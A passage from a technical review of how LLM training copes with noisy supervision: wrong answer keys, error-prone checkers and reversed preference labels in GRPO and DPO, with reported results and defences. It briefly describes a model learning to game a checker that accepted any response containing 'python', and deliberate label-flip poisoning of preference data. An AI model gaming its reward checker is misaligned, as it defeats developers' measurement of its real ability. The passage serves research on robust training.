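| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

The model improved a great deal with 90% inactive errors, even though only 80 problems had a usable key, but 90% active errors left it worse than before training. At 50% and 70%, the two kinds of error led to almost the same maths scores and differed mainly in their effect on the broader tests.

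As with image classifiers, the errors took effect late. With half the keys wrong, the accuracy of the model's most common answer at first improved at about the same rate on problems with right and wrong keys, and fell behind on those with wrong keys only later. Yang and colleagues used this delay to repair keys during training, replacing a problem's key with the model's most common answer when that answer was stable and becoming more common. At 50% active noise, this raised the maths average from 35.5 to 41.9.

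Keeping only low-loss examples, a standard remedy for wrong labels in image classification, lowered the same average to 18.1. In this setting, a low loss often means that every attempt already passes, so the model has nothing to learn from that example.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated more errors. They replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer, generally using 2,048 problems and GRPO. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most combinations of model and subject performed about as well as on clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even with 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, began to deteriorate at 50%.

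On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however much of the answer key was wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the key. Its written reasoning also supported its final answers less often than Qwen's did. After further pretraining on mathematical text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a Llama model did learn with 70% of the key wrong.

Two features of such experiments may make the tolerance look greater than it is. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved in between 1 and 15 of 16 attempts, so the model could already reach a right answer to each one. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang built noisy keys from model answers that had been marked wrong, and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. In Zhu and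 Kang's own tests, performance fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A wrong key misjudges the same problem in the same way every time. A checker may instead err at random from one attempt to the next. Let a be the share of wrong answers it accepts and b the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors depend on nothing else, the expected reward is

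a + (1 − a − b) × p

This is a constant plus a multiple of the true pass rate, the same form as the noisy risk of a symmetric loss under uniform noise. Maximising expected reward still favours right answers as long as a + b is below 1. MaxRL maximises the logarithm of this expression, which resembles log loss with forward correction. It also still favours right answers but loses most of its emphasis on hard problems. With a and b both at 10% and unlimited attempts, the weight it gives a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 is 7.4 instead of 100.

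*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same boundary for GRPO and tests it by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. In the paper's idealised model, noise below the boundary slows learning but doesn't change the final result. A real training run may stop long before reaching that result. With a + b at 0.7, the Qwen model scored about 15 or 16 after two passes through the data, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker.

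The effect of errors also depends on how they cluster. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed every result in a problem's group of attempts, scores late in training stayed within one point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

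Reversing the grades of 10% of individual attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups. The best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise. GRPO's scaling probably explains part of this. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail and the checker passes one by mistake, that attempt gets a large positive weight. Reversing the whole group instead gives 16 equal rewards, which produce no update.

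Real checkers make systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on a maths benchmark and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment in their survey, a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A bounded loss does not prevent this, because the wrong responses have the highest expected reward.

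### One reversed comparison

For tasks without an answer key, developers often ask people which of two responses is better. They usually model these preferences by giving each response a score and training with two-class log loss, with the difference between the scores as the margin. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, a response's score is β × ln(its probability under the current model / its probability under the starting model), where β is a constant.

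Suppose the model scores the better response 4 points higher, but the annotator clicked the wrong one. The model assigns the recorded preference a probability of 0.018, which gives a log loss of 4.02 and a weight of 0.98 on the margin. A correctly recorded comparison with the same scores has a weight of 0.018, so it takes about 55 of them to balance the error. Under expected-misclassification loss, both have a weight of 0.018, so one correct comparison balances the error.

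The two losses also differ in how much reversing a record changes its update. Let p be the model's probability for the correct preference. Under log loss, a correct record pulls the margin up with a weight of 1 − p and a reversed one pulls it down with a weight of p, so the difference is always exactly 1. Under expected-misclassification loss, the difference is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5 and here only 0.035.

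*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this constant to defend against someone who deliberately reverses comparisons. When each response has a fixed list of features, reversing a comparison changes the update by at most β times the distance between the two responses' lists. This distance corresponds to leverage, and it can be calculated before training without knowing which labels are wrong. The defence removes the pairs with the largest distances or gives them less weight, which also affects some correct comparisons.

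### Bounded losses for preferences

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces log loss with symmetric losses, including 1 − p. The theorem on noise tolerance also applies to comparisons. Because swapping the two responses swaps the label, annotators' bias towards whichever response comes first has the same effect on the risk as uniform noise, provided the order is random. This equivalence fails if the order carries information. For example, when a stronger model's response always comes first, the errors concentrate on the pairs in which the weaker model did better, so the noise depends on the input.

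Because they do not reward honest probabilities, these losses can recover which response is better but not by how much.

In one test, the network had to learn from 10,000 comparisons which of two handwritten digits was larger. The larger digit usually won these comparisons. For the language-model test, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. Another model then judged how often Llama's responses beat reference responses.

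| Reversed comparisons | Digits, log loss | Digits, 1 − p | Anthropic HH, log loss | Anthropic HH, 1 − p | UltraFeedback, log loss | UltraFeedback, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 89.8% | 91.2% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

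The bounded loss does better in every row, but by much less for the language model. That model was already pretrained and was trained on each comparison only once, so it had little chance to memorise errors, while the digit network trained for 100 epochs. On UltraFeedback, more than half of the final 5.2-point gap was already there with no labels reversed. This may be because the original comparisons contain errors, or the bounded loss may help for some other reason.

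Newer methods try to identify the wrong comparisons. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a reliability between 0 and 1. The reliability stays at 1 if the model's predictions match the label, but can fall to 0 if they strongly contradict it, and training then treats the comparison as reversed. In tests with 10% to 30% of labels reversed, the method's win rate did not fall as the noise grew, and it exceeded that of DPO trained on the original labels.

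They also prove a limit on any such method. If half of all comparisons were reversed, even someone who knew the true scores exactly would misjudge whether a given comparison was reversed with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)), where d is the true difference in scores. That is 27% for a difference of 1 and 1.8% for a difference of 4. However good the model is, a surprising label is therefore good evidence of an error only when one response is clearly better.

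*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) allows for close calls by treating each comparison as correct, reversed or tied. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, this method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and the next best method won 55.5%.

Most of these experiments reverse labels at random, although real annotators' errors aren't random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also reverses comparisons according to response length, so that the data favour shorter responses. Its method, which gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins, predicted held-out preferences more accurately than other noise-resistant methods under both kinds of error.
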